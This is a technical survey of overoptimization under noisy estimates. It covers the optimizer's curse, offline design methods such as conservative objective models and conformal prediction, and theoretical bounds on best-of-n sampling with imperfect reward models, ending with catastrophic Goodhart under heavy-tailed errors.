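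The term "lower confidence bound" can mislead, because the same formula, ŷ − κs, is optimistic for an engineer ranking designs to minimize cost and pessimistic for someone maximizing reward. In both cases, using it means assuming that the true value will be lower than predicted, which is good for a cost but bad for a reward. The optimistic criterion for maximizing is the *upper* confidence bound. Checking whether a method rewards or penalizes uncertainty is safer than relying on its name.

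### Correcting for the optimizer's curse

How large should the penalty be? Smith and Winkler give a principled answer for estimates with known error. Their method starts from a prior, a distribution of true values that the analyst expects before seeing any estimates. It combines the prior with each estimate by Bayes' rule and picks the option with the highest resulting mean, called the posterior mean. When the prior and the errors are both normal,

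posterior mean = (prior variance × score + error variance × prior mean) / (prior variance + error variance)

With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, the posterior mean is the score divided by (1 + error variance). An answer that scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5. An answer that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2.0, so it now ranks above the first.

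If both error variances were 1, the scores would shrink to 1.5 and 1.25 and their order would stay the same, just as halving every score changed no choice in the earlier example. A correction can improve best-of-n's answers only if it distinguishes answers the reward model scores reliably from those it doesn't.

Subtracting a fixed number of standard errors, κ, is a cruder version of the same idea. In the example, the error standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, so the two answers tie at κ = 1 and the second ranks higher at any larger κ. The methods differ more for poor answers. Shrinkage raises a score of −1 with an error variance of 1 to −0.5, because the score is more likely to be an underestimate, while the penalty at κ = 1 lowers it to −2. Kriging predictions already include shrinkage, since they move towards the overall mean as the correlation with tested designs falls. Subtracting standard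 errors from them adds further caution, which makes sense if the engineer doubts the fitted parameters or especially wants to avoid bad outcomes.

Choosing by posterior mean removes all of the expected disappointment, provided the prior and the error variances are right. The posterior mean is the average true value given all the scores, and the choice depends only on those scores, so the chosen option is worth its posterior mean on average. Choosing by raw score can lead to substantial disappointment even when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that an error in their original simulation had made this disappointment look too small. For three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 standard errors, up from 0.22 in the original. At a spacing of two standard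 errors, it is 0.21, up from 0.05.

Errors that the options share bias the selected option's estimate less. The 2006 paper, reproduced in part in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), gives an example with two equally good options. The analyst is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each one by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors are always the same, it is too high only half the time, and there is no bias on average.

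As Ben-Haim points out, the difficulty is getting the probabilities. The estimates themselves can help set part of the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes a hierarchical version of the method, which shrinks each estimate towards a mixture of the prior mean and the average estimate. In best-of-n, the mean and variance of the scores are easy to calculate from many samples. But that variance is the sum of the variance in true reward and the variance of the errors, and separating the two requires trusted ratings of at least some answers as well as the scores.

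*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates are arguably most sensitive to the choice of prior when results are selected for being high. The paper proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. Misestimating the error variance can be just as harmful. If the answer that scored 3.0 has an error variance of 1 but the estimate is 0.25, its score shrinks to 2.4 instead of 1.5, and it wins again. A search over thousands of answers will tend to find ones like this, with scores that are too high and error estimates that are too low.

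## Design experiments with a fixed surrogate

Offline model-based optimization means choosing a new design using only measurements of old ones. Researchers use it for proteins, molecules and robots, where testing each new design is slow, costly or dangerous. It resembles best-of-n more closely than ordinary surrogate optimization does, because offline optimization and best-of-n both rely on a model fitted to a fixed set of data, and neither corrects that model with real tests before the final choice.

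*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), a widely used set of test problems for these methods, explains why the search can succeed. If a design's value is the sum of contributions from separate parts, the data may contain the best version of every part but never all in the same design. A search can combine the best versions if the surrogate has learned what each part contributes. But better designs usually lie some way from most of the data, where the surrogate is less accurate. A search that stays very close to the data therefore misses most of the possible improvement.

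No method can resolve this conflict in general. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs about a class of smooth, bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A surrogate can learn these functions with a small average error, and an optimizer with access to the true function quickly finds the minimum. Yet no algorithm that sees only a practical number of random samples can guarantee a result closer than about 0.5 to the minimum, because the minimum's location depends on details that such samples almost never reveal. Qian and colleagues also prove that accuracy along the optimizer's own path would be enough, but the available data may not provide it.

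Training a surrogate on comparisons helps only partly. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that a surrogate should learn to rank designs instead of predicting their values. Developers already train reward models this way. In the paper's error bound, more data does not remove the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter, which compare a nearly optimal design with a worse one.

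### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate to give lower scores to the designs that a search of it would find. During training, their program starts from designs in the data and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent, each of which changes the design variables in the direction that raises the score fastest. It then adjusts the surrogate to minimize

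½ × (average squared error on the data) + α × (average score of searched designs − average score of data designs)

The α term lowers the surrogate's scores for designs found by search and raises its scores for designs in the dataset, so that scores don't fall for every design. The final search starts from the best known design and takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region that training has corrected.

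If the surrogate could take any value at each design independently, minimizing this sum for a given set of searched designs would give

score = measured value − α × (density ratio − 1)

Here the density ratio is a design's frequency among the searched designs divided by its frequency in the data. With α = 0.1, a ratio of 11 lowers a design's score by one point. A real network can't adjust each design's score separately, so it also lowers the scores of similar designs.

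The paper proves that if α is large enough and the true function doesn't change too abruptly, the average score of the searched designs is no higher than their average true value, though individual designs can still be overrated.

The clearest benefit of the conservative surrogate is stability. True value stayed high as the search continued, whereas with an ordinary surrogate it rose for some number of steps and then fell. *SOO-Bench*, a benchmark described in *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025), measures this stability directly.

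The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) describes another way to choose the number of steps, by training a classifier to distinguish searched designs from the original data and limiting the search according to its output. This method needs no true values, but it measures how far the search has drifted from the data, not whether the designs have become worse.

### Conditioning by adaptive sampling

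Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, keep an ordinary surrogate and restrict the search instead. They first fit a generative model, called the prior, to known designs. The search model starts as a copy of it, and the program then repeats these steps:

1. Sample designs from the search model and predict their values, with uncertainty.
2. Set a target, such as the highest prediction in the batch.
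3. Weight each design by its predicted chance of reaching the target, multiplied by its probability under the prior and divided by its probability under the search model.
4. Refit the search model to the weighted designs.

The aim is a distribution in which each design's probability is proportional to its prior probability times its chance of reaching the target. Suppose the prior produces design A once in a thousand samples and design B once in a billion. If A has a 50% chance of reaching the target and B is certain to, A is still 500,000 times as likely as B. Best-of-n also multiplies a base probability by a factor that rises with the score. Repeated refitting is needed only because designs that reach an ambitious target are too rare to find by sampling from the prior.

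Brookes and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins. Nobody had measured the new designs, so they took the true values from a Gaussian process fitted to real measurements. They trained neural-network surrogates on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth of the data and gave each of eight methods a budget of 10,000 samples. A closely related method without the prior found proteins with high predicted but low true fluorescence. With the prior, proteins with higher predictions were also brighter, and the method reached the highest true fluorescence of the eight. They repeated each comparison only three times.

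### Conformal prediction for designed inputs

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) estimates how wrong the surrogate's predictions might be, without changing the surrogate or the search. Ordinary conformal prediction holds back some measured designs, records the surrogate's error on each, and finds a margin that covers 90% of those errors. The prediction for a new design, plus or minus this margin, contains the true value at least 90% of the time. This holds for any surrogate, but only if the new design is drawn from the same distribution as the held-back ones, which is not the case for a design found by search.

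The correction is to weight each held-back error by the density ratio, so errors on designs the search favours count for more. The new design gets a weight too, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. If that weight is more than 10% of the total, the interval is infinite as well, because the data contain too little evidence about designs of that kind. (A version for small data sets uses all the data for both training and calibration, at the cost of refitting the surrogate many times.)

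Their first test used all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, each measured in the laboratory at a red and a blue wavelength. The program chose designs with probability proportional to e^(k × prediction), so a larger k favored high predictions more strongly. Soft best-of-n approaches the same distribution when its base policy is uniform and its temperature is 1/k. For blue fluorescence, the intervals widened as k increased and contained the measured value about 90% of the time, and at most 92.4%. For red fluorescence, the share of designs whose whole interval lay above the brightness of a natural parent protein fell once k exceeded 2. The average prediction kept rising, so a designer who looked only at predictions would have had no reason to stop increasing k.

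The second test used laboratory data on about 8.6 million variants of a virus shell. Coverage was again close to 90%. Average interval width changed little up to k = 4, but at k = 7 more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals, and the paper suggests stopping at 4 or 5. However, average true quality was still rising at k = 7, so stopping earlier would have made the predictions more certain but the designs worse on average. A wide interval is therefore not evidence of overoptimization.

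This method suits best-of-n unusually well, because the density ratio depends only on an answer's rank and never exceeds n. Suppose a developer has trusted ratings for m answers drawn from the base policy. Their weights add up to about m, while a selected answer can have a weight of n. The developer therefore needs about 9n ratings to guarantee finite 90% intervals, or 900 at n = 100 and 9,000 at n = 1,000. The ratings can come from many prompts, provided they are typical of the prompts users will send. The developer must first convert reward scores to the rating scale. The 90% coverage is an average over selected answers, so choosing among several of them by their intervals would bring back the winner's curse.

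### Benchmark results

Design-Bench scores run from 0 for the worst design in a problem's full data set to 1 for the best, and a new design can exceed 1. The methods see only part of the data, usually without the best designs. Qian and colleagues compare 25 methods on five of the problems, taking most of the results from an earlier study:

| Problem | Source of true value | Best design in the data supplied | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative objective model | Adaptive sampling |
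|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | Simulation | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | Simulation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Superconductor | Learned model | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA) | Laboratory data on every sequence | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| TF-Bind-10 (DNA) | Laboratory data on every sequence | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mean rank among 25 methods | | | 12.0 | 10.3 | 16.7 |

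Conservative training helps greatly on Ant, where plain gradient ascent does worse than the data it started from. On the DNA and superconductor problems, conservative training makes little difference or slightly hurts. The paper's own new method, which learns from sequences of improving designs, has the best mean rank, 3.1.

The original results for conservative models looked stronger. In 2021, Trabucco and colleagues reported an average of 0.985 over seven problems, against 0.852 for the next best method. Much of that lead came from Hopper, a robot-controller design problem on which the conservative model scored about 2.06. According to *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024), later studies leave Hopper out because its implementation contains a bug. Without Hopper, the conservative model averages about 0.81 and adaptive sampling 0.79.

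As a guide to best-of-n, these scores are also too high for every method. The benchmark measures the true value of all 128 designs a method submits and counts only the best. A best-of-n user gets a single untested answer, so the median of the 128 is a closer comparison. For the conservative model, the median design was worse than the best design already in the data on three of the four problems with continuous variables. On Ant, the median design scored 0.52.

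### When the true value is another learned model

Three of the seven problems in the 2021 comparison used a learned model's predictions as the true values. For Superconductor, the model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its predictions on held-out materials had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the measurements, but that doesn't show how accurate it is on materials found by a search. A random forest's predictions are averages of values in its training data, so it predicts a plausible temperature even for an impossible material.

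Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfident Oracles*, tested how much the choice of evaluating model matters. They compared 12 design methods on a protein problem and a DNA problem, retraining the evaluating model with five random seeds. On the protein problem, three different methods came first depending on the seed, and changing the evaluating model's architecture moved one method from last place to second. On the DNA problem the same method always won, but the paper attributes this to sequences that were unlike the evaluating model's training data and therefore scored unreliably, so the search had apparently exploited the evaluating model as well as the surrogate.

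The results on Ant, D'Kitty and the two TF-Bind problems therefore deserve more weight, as do the laboratory measurements in Fannjiang and colleagues' tests. The same caution applies to language-model experiments that use a gold reward model as the true reward.

### What carries over to best-of-n

How much protection a search needs depends partly on which designs it can reach. Gradient ascent on Ant can change 60 numbers freely and produce robot bodies that no data source would contain. In TF-Bind-8, every eight-letter sequence is a real piece of DNA and the data cover half of them, which probably explains why plain gradient ascent works well there. Best-of-n is similarly limited to answers the base policy can write, but human comparisons cover a far smaller share of the possible answers than the TF-Bind-8 data cover of the possible sequences.

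Best-of-n therefore already has the main safeguard of adaptive sampling, a prior that limits the search. Adaptive sampling ranked poorly in the benchmark, but this is not strong evidence against the safeguard. Trabucco and colleagues suspect that the generative models were too imprecise for problems with many variables, and a language model is a much better model of text than those models were of robot bodies.

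Conservative training probably transfers less well. In gradient search, two designs can have the same score but very different density ratios, because one resembles the data and the other doesn't. The penalty then separates them. In best-of-n, answers with equal scores also have equal density ratios relative to the base policy, so under the idealized formula above they get equal penalties and the order never changes. The penalty could still help if the reward model's training answers came from a different source, or if the network learned to mark down features common among winning answers, such as length. But it would then mark down good long answers too. (A later section covers penalties based on uncertainty about each answer.)

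Best-of-n can only return answers that the base policy writes, so it will almost never find some of the reward model's errors. If the base policy would produce a particular overrated answer once in a trillion samples, best-of-1,000 returns it at most once in a billion attempts, whereas gradient search on the same reward model might find it directly. Best-of-n returns more common errors much more often as n grows. If one answer in a thousand is bad but the reward model scores it above all the others, best-of-16 returns such an answer 1.6% of the time, best-of-100 9.5% and best-of-1,000 63%.

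## Proofs from average reward-model error

Best-of-n sampling makes an answer at most n times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the average size of the reward model's errors on base-policy answers is known, this cap also limits how much harm those errors can do.

### A limit from the mean squared error

Let ε² be the mean squared difference between proxy reward and true reward over the base policy's answers to a prompt, with both rewards on the same scale. Write w for an answer's density ratio. The average error on selected answers equals the base policy's average of w × |error|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares, so

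average error on selected answers ≤ √(average of w² × ε²)

average of w² = average of w over the selected answers ≤ n, so the error is at most √(n·ε²)

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1. The limit is 0.1 at n = 1, 0.4 at n = 16 and 1 at n = 100. No answer can be overrated by more than 1 on this scale, so the limit rules nothing out from n = 100 onwards. Using the exact density n·u^(n−1) instead of the cap makes the average of w² equal to n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2, so the limit reaches 1 at about n = 200 instead.

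The limit is nearly reached when all the error is in a few answers. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1 to the 1% of answers that should get 0, and scores the rest correctly and below 1. Then ε is again 0.1. Best-of-100 returns a bad answer 63% of the time, so its average error is 0.63. In the earlier example with independent normal errors, ε is 1 and the limit at n = 1,000 is 32, but the selected answer's score is inflated by only 2.29.

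### Choosing n from the error and the coverage

The limit above covers only the cost of a larger search. To choose n, a developer also needs to know the benefit. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare best-of-n with a hypothetical better policy and ask how far its average true reward can fall short. (The paper calls this shortfall "regret".)

The benefit depends on coverage, because best-of-n can't return good answers that the base policy almost never writes. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C, the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the better policy's answers. A large C means poor coverage. If a tenth of the base policy's answers are correct, and the better policy is the base policy restricted to those, every correct answer becomes ten times as likely and C = 10.

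For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the bound is

shortfall ≤ C·log(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²)

provided n is at least some constant times C·log(1/ε).

The proof compares best-of-n with a hypothetical procedure that uses the same n draws to imitate the better policy. The procedure accepts each draw with a probability that rises with the draw's density ratio under the better policy. A developer couldn't run it without already having the better policy. Best-of-n always matches or beats the procedure's proxy reward because it takes the highest-scoring of the same draws. Best-of-n can fall short in true reward only if the imitation is poor or the reward model is wrong about the answers. The formula's first term bounds the failure of the imitation and shrinks as n grows, and its second term is the limit derived above. The formula also covers the smaller term from the reward model's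 error on the imitated answers.

The two terms are equal when

n = (C·log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3)

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives n of about 277. Each term is then about 0.17, so the total shortfall is at most 0.33. Minimizing the sum exactly gives n of about 439 but lowers the bound only to 0.31. The missing constants also matter little here. A version in the paper's appendix that includes them guarantees a shortfall of at most about 0.41 at n = 277.

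With ε = 0.1, which doesn't sound like a large error on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula gives a best n of about 38 and bounds the shortfall at 1.23. The shortfall can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is useless even at its best n.

### The worst cases behind the bound

Huang and colleagues also prove that better mathematics can't rescue best-of-n from this rate. One of their constructions needs only three answers. Here it is for n = 277, C = 10 and ε = 0.01:

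| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Best | 10% | 1 | 0.98 |
| Overrated | 0.18% | 0.83 | 1 |

Best-of-n selects the overrated answer whenever it is drawn, which happens in 39% of searches with 277 draws. The average loss is about 0.07. With best-of-46, the average loss would be about 0.02, because 46 draws nearly always include the best answer and seldom include the overrated one.

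Even a million draws on this problem would lose only 0.17, the gap between the best answer and the overrated one. Making best-of-10,000 do worse requires a different construction, in which the overrated answer is rarer (one in 20,000) and worthless. The √n term is thus an envelope over many different bad cases, and it doesn't predict how true reward changes with n on any single prompt.

A second construction shows that, for every n, there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n falls short by roughly ε^(2/3). If C is at least 16, every method falls short on some problem by at least ¼√(C·ε²), which is proportional to ε. Reducing ε tenfold therefore reduces this lower bound tenfold but improves the best-of-n guarantee only by a factor of about 4.6.

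### Average and worst-case coverage

Best-of-n does much better if the *largest* density ratio of the better policy is small, not just the average one. Call the largest ratio C_max. The bound becomes

shortfall ≤ e^(−n/C_max) + √(n·ε²)

again up to constants and for n of at least C_max. With C_max = 10 and ε = 0.01, a search with n = 46 guarantees a shortfall of about 0.08. At ε = 0.1, n = 23 guarantees 0.58, which is weak but no longer empty. The rate is now proportional to ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, so tuned best-of-n is close to the best any method could guarantee.

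Tasks with right and wrong answers can satisfy this condition. In the example where a tenth of the answers are correct, every correct answer has a density ratio of 10, so the average and the maximum are both 10.

The average and maximum density ratios can also be very different. In the hard construction of Huang and colleagues, the base policy gives its answers probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, while the better policy gives them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The density ratio doubles with each answer. If it stops growing after the tenth, its average is about 4.3 and its maximum is 1,024. The better policy gets part of its advantage from answers that the base policy hardly ever writes, and a best-of-n search large enough to find them also finds the reward model's rare mistakes. Open-ended writing may well be closer to this case, though the paper doesn't measure it.

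### A sampler with a separate caution parameter

Best-of-n has one setting, n, which decides both how many candidates the search sees and how far it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate these two jobs. Their sampler has a caution parameter β and aims for the policy that maximizes

average proxy reward − β × ½(average density ratio − 1)

The quantity multiplied by β is a version of the chi-squared divergence, so this is chi-squared regularization. It penalizes the density ratio averaged over the policy's own answers, which is the quantity that controlled the error in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument. Under the optimal policy, an answer's density ratio is (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below a cut-off λ.

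The sampler approximates that policy as follows:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the weights max(0, (score − λ)/β) average exactly 1 over the n answers.
3. Draw n answers again (the experiments reuse the first set) and go through them in order.
4. Accept each answer with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight any score could have, and return the first one accepted.
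5. If the sampler accepts none, return one more draw from the base policy. The experiments fall back on best-of-n instead.

Suppose four draws score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their weights depend on β:

| Score | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.05 only the top answer has any weight, so the sampler picks the same answer as best-of-4. At β = 0.5 it is only slightly more likely to pick answers with higher scores.

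With many draws, the weights settle down. The guarantee, again without constants, is

shortfall ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

This formula doesn't contain n. The sampler needs roughly (1/β)·log(1/(βε)) draws to approximate its target policy, and further draws only improve the approximation. For any n, the target policy makes no answer more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the base policy. The total loss is the sum of β·C from too much caution and ε²/β from too little, which is smallest at β = ε/√C.

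| C = 10, constants ignored | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: recommended n | 277 | 38 |
| Best-of-n: guaranteed shortfall | 0.33 | 1.23 |
| Chi-squared sampler: draws needed | about 3,300 | about 180 |
| Chi-squared sampler: guaranteed shortfall | 0.09 | 0.95 |

The better guarantee requires many more samples, and at ε = 0.1 it still rules out very little. Huang and colleagues prove that any method needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reach the ideal rate.

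The paper calls the sampler "scaling-monotonic", which is a stronger claim than it proves. If the sampler beats its guarantee at a small n, its true reward can still fall as n grows, though not below the guarantee. The best β depends on C and ε, so a developer who doesn't know them has to tune β instead of n. The advantage over tuning n is that a reasonable β stays reasonable when the sampling budget changes.

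Replacing the chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty gives the distribution that soft best-of-n converges to, whose density ratios grow exponentially with the score. At a temperature of β = 0.1, a ratio can reach e^10, about 22,000, while the chi-squared version stays below about 11. According to Huang and colleagues, no choice of β gives the KL version the same guarantee in general.

### Experiments with the sampler

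Huang and colleagues tested the sampler on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the benchmark MMLU. They generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and drew 50 random subsets for each comparison. These are the results on GSM8K with Mistral-7B as the base policy, as percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single draw:

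| Reward model | Parameters | Chi-squared sampler, best β | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | +4% | −12% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +25% | +22% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +57% | +58% |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | +53% | +64% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 does worse than no search, but the sampler does not. With the strongest, the sampler scores about ten points lower than best-of-n. A small enough β should reproduce best-of-n, so that gap probably reflects the range of β tested.

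The comparison favours the sampler, because it uses the best β for each case while best-of-n is fixed at n = 8,192. When Huang and colleagues tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong grading, which makes average and worst-case coverage equal, so their theory predicts little room for improvement. They also tried AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares open-ended answers, but with only 128 questions and five subsets the results were too noisy to separate the methods. The experiments therefore support the claim that the sampler is safer than best-of-n when n is much too large, but they don't show that it beats a well-chosen n, and they barely test the open-ended setting where the theory predicts it should.

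The theory was clearly too pessimistic for one GSM8K prompt that the paper examines in detail. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer. Best-of-n therefore gets safer as n grows, because a large enough search always finds that answer.

### Ranking error and win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal. Unlike Huang and colleagues, whose paper Block co-wrote, they say that tuned best-of-n mostly did better in the earlier experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed.

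The main objection to these proofs concerns how they measure error. Tripling every score changes the squared error but not the answer that best-of-n returns. Best-of-n makes the same choice after any increasing transformation of the scores, so its bound holds for whichever transformation gives the smallest ε, which partly solves this problem. A harder problem is that developers train reward models on comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true reward to compare the scores with.

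Sriraman and Block replace squared error with ranking error, the chance that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two base-policy answers is better (a tie on one side only counts as half a disagreement). They also replace average true reward with win rate, the chance that the returned answer beats a fresh draw from the base policy. Write η for the ranking error. For any M, and up to constants, the proof gives

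shortfall in win rate ≤ (M + n)·η + excess(M) + e^(−n/M)

Here excess(M) is the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the base policy's. If the better policy never makes a response more than 10 times as likely as the base policy does, the excess is zero at M = 10. With a ranking error of 0.1%, sampling n = 69 responses then guarantees a shortfall of at most about 0.08.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a win rate more than a logarithmic factor better than that of tuned best-of-n. Large n still causes overoptimization, because the term n·η grows with n.

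With less accurate reward models, the guarantee stops being useful at small n. At a ranking error of 10%, n·η reaches 0.5 at n = 5, which is the most that a single draw from the base policy can fall short, since its win rate is 50%. In the example with independent normal errors, the reward model misorders a quarter of all pairs, so n·η reaches 0.5 at n = 2. Yet best-of-100 wins about 92% of comparisons in that example, and more draws would still help. "Optimal" here means that no other method has a much better worst-case guarantee, but the guarantee can still be useless for a particular reward model.

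When developers measure win rate against a different model, as many benchmarks do, the error term is multiplied by that model's largest density ratio relative to the base policy. This ratio could be enormous for long texts if the two models are dissimilar.

### Choosing at random from the top scores

To stop overoptimization at large n, Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule than the chi-squared sampler. Draw n answers, keep the top n/M by score, and return one of them at random. With M = 100 and n = 10,000, the rule picks one of the 100 highest-scoring answers. As n grows, the result approaches a random draw from the best-scoring 1% of the base policy's answers, so the density ratio stays at about M. The guarantee, up to constants, is

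shortfall in win rate ≤ excess(M) + M·η + 1/n

For n up to M, the rule is ordinary best-of-n. With a very large n and M = 100, the returned answer outscores 99.5% of base-policy answers on average, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100, under the same cap on the density ratio. That is a small gain for a hundred times the sampling. A developer who knows a good M could set n = M instead. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant unless a user needs performance that doesn't fall with n, and they suspect the new rule is too conservative in practice.

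### Why the two results are compatible

The two papers make different assumptions and measure different outcomes, so both can be right. Huang and colleagues' hard cases depend on rare answers with large errors. Win rate ignores the size of a loss, so a slightly worse answer counts the same as a disastrous one. A method can therefore have an excellent win rate and still lose a lot of average reward on a few terrible answers. Sriraman and Block prove that a small ranking error doesn't guarantee a small shortfall in average reward.

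Conversely, a reward model can have a tiny squared error and still misorder many pairs of answers. Suppose 90% of answers have true rewards within 0.001 of each other, and the reward model's error on each answer is 0.002, up or down at random. It then misorders at least a fifth of all pairs. This hardly affects average reward, since the misordered answers are almost equally good, but it can greatly affect win rate. Sriraman and Block construct cases where the chi-squared sampler, even with the best β, has a far larger shortfall in win rate than their own rule.

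When every answer is either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. For open-ended answers, the choice between these measures depends on whether very bad answers do disproportionate harm. If they do, win rate is the wrong measure and the more pessimistic analysis applies.

Some preferences don't fit any numerical reward, such as when a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) extends the framework to such cases. Its method chooses a mixture of the n candidates that no single candidate beats on average, according to a learned preference model. The guaranteed bound is proportional to that model's error times the worst coverage of *any* policy, which equals one divided by the probability of the base policy's least likely answer. For all but very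 short text, this number is so large that the guarantee isn't useful in practice. The paper proves, however, that the rate can't be improved in general.

### Soft selection and the largest error

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for best-of-n that stays finite as n grows. The bound uses the reward model's largest error on any answer instead of its mean squared error. If that largest error is small, overoptimization is obviously limited, because an unlimited search returns the top-scoring answer, which can be worse than the truly best answer by at most twice the error. As n goes to infinity, the paper's bound is never tighter than this twice-the-error limit. Reward models are also likely to have a very large error on at least one possible text.

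For soft best-of-n, the upper bound combines an exponentially weighted reward-model error, which lies between the average and maximum errors, with a penalty for not always taking the top score. Aminian and colleagues give a condition under which this bound is lower than the one for ordinary best-of-n, but that doesn't prove better performance. Their small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter base policy gives more direct evidence. With a weak reward model, quality (as judged by another language model) fell at large n, and softer selection reduced the fall. Soft selection is therefore a plausible safeguard, but these results don't provide a rule for setting its temperature.

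### Estimating the error and the coverage

To use any of these formulas, a developer has to estimate ε, which is hard for the errors that matter most. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worthless but gets a perfect score, and the reward model is right about everything else. Then ε is about 0.03, and the √(n·ε²) limit no longer rules anything out at n = 1,000. A developer who collects 100 trusted ratings has a 90% chance of seeing none of the bad answers and concluding that ε is zero.

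A developer can pool ratings across prompts to bound the average inflation without knowing ε for each prompt, because the average of √(n·ε²) over prompts is at most √(n·(average ε²)). This bound only weakly limits the inflation on a single unusual prompt, where the reward model may be much worse than average.

Coverage is harder to pool because it can vary widely from prompt to prompt. On a mathematics problem that the base policy solves half the time, C is 2. On one it solves once in a thousand attempts, C is 1,000. In that case, with ε = 0.01, the best-of-n formula gives about 6,000 samples but no guarantee. For an essay or advice, the better policy is hypothetical, and there is no obvious way to measure C.

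Even with exact values of ε and C, the bound doesn't account for how the errors are distributed. If every score is off by exactly 0.1, ε is 0.1 and the selected answer is never overrated by more than 0.1, whatever n is. If 1% of answers are off by 1, ε is also 0.1, but best-of-100 overrates its answer by 0.63 on average. The bound is the same in both cases, so a developer who followed it would search far too little in the first. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) similarly criticize analyses based on average error and coverage for leaving out the shape of the score distribution, which can determine whether caution helps or merely wastes samples.

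## Evidence from the tails of the reward distribution

At n = 1,000, 95% of best-of-n searches return an answer from the top 0.3% of the base policy's proxy scores, so the reward model's errors on the other 99.7% hardly matter. Guarantees based on average error don't account for this. A sharper analysis requires knowing how quickly high scores become rare and which answers get them.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL limit

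Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually limit its KL divergence from the base policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this limit can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution.

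Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is t^−3. A new policy raises that chance to 10/t and leaves the relative odds within each group unchanged. Scores above t average 1.5t, so the average score rises by about 15 whatever t is. The main cost in KL divergence is

(10/t) × log((10/t) / t^−3)

The total divergence is about 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore keep the whole gain in score while its divergence shrinks towards zero. This fails with lighter tails, because extreme scores are too rare. With an exponential tail the divergence settles at about 10 nats, and with a normal tail it grows with t.

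If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is near zero has an average true reward close to the base policy's or lower. The proxy reward can then rise without limit while the true reward doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that policies with this failure exist within any KL limit, but training may not find them.

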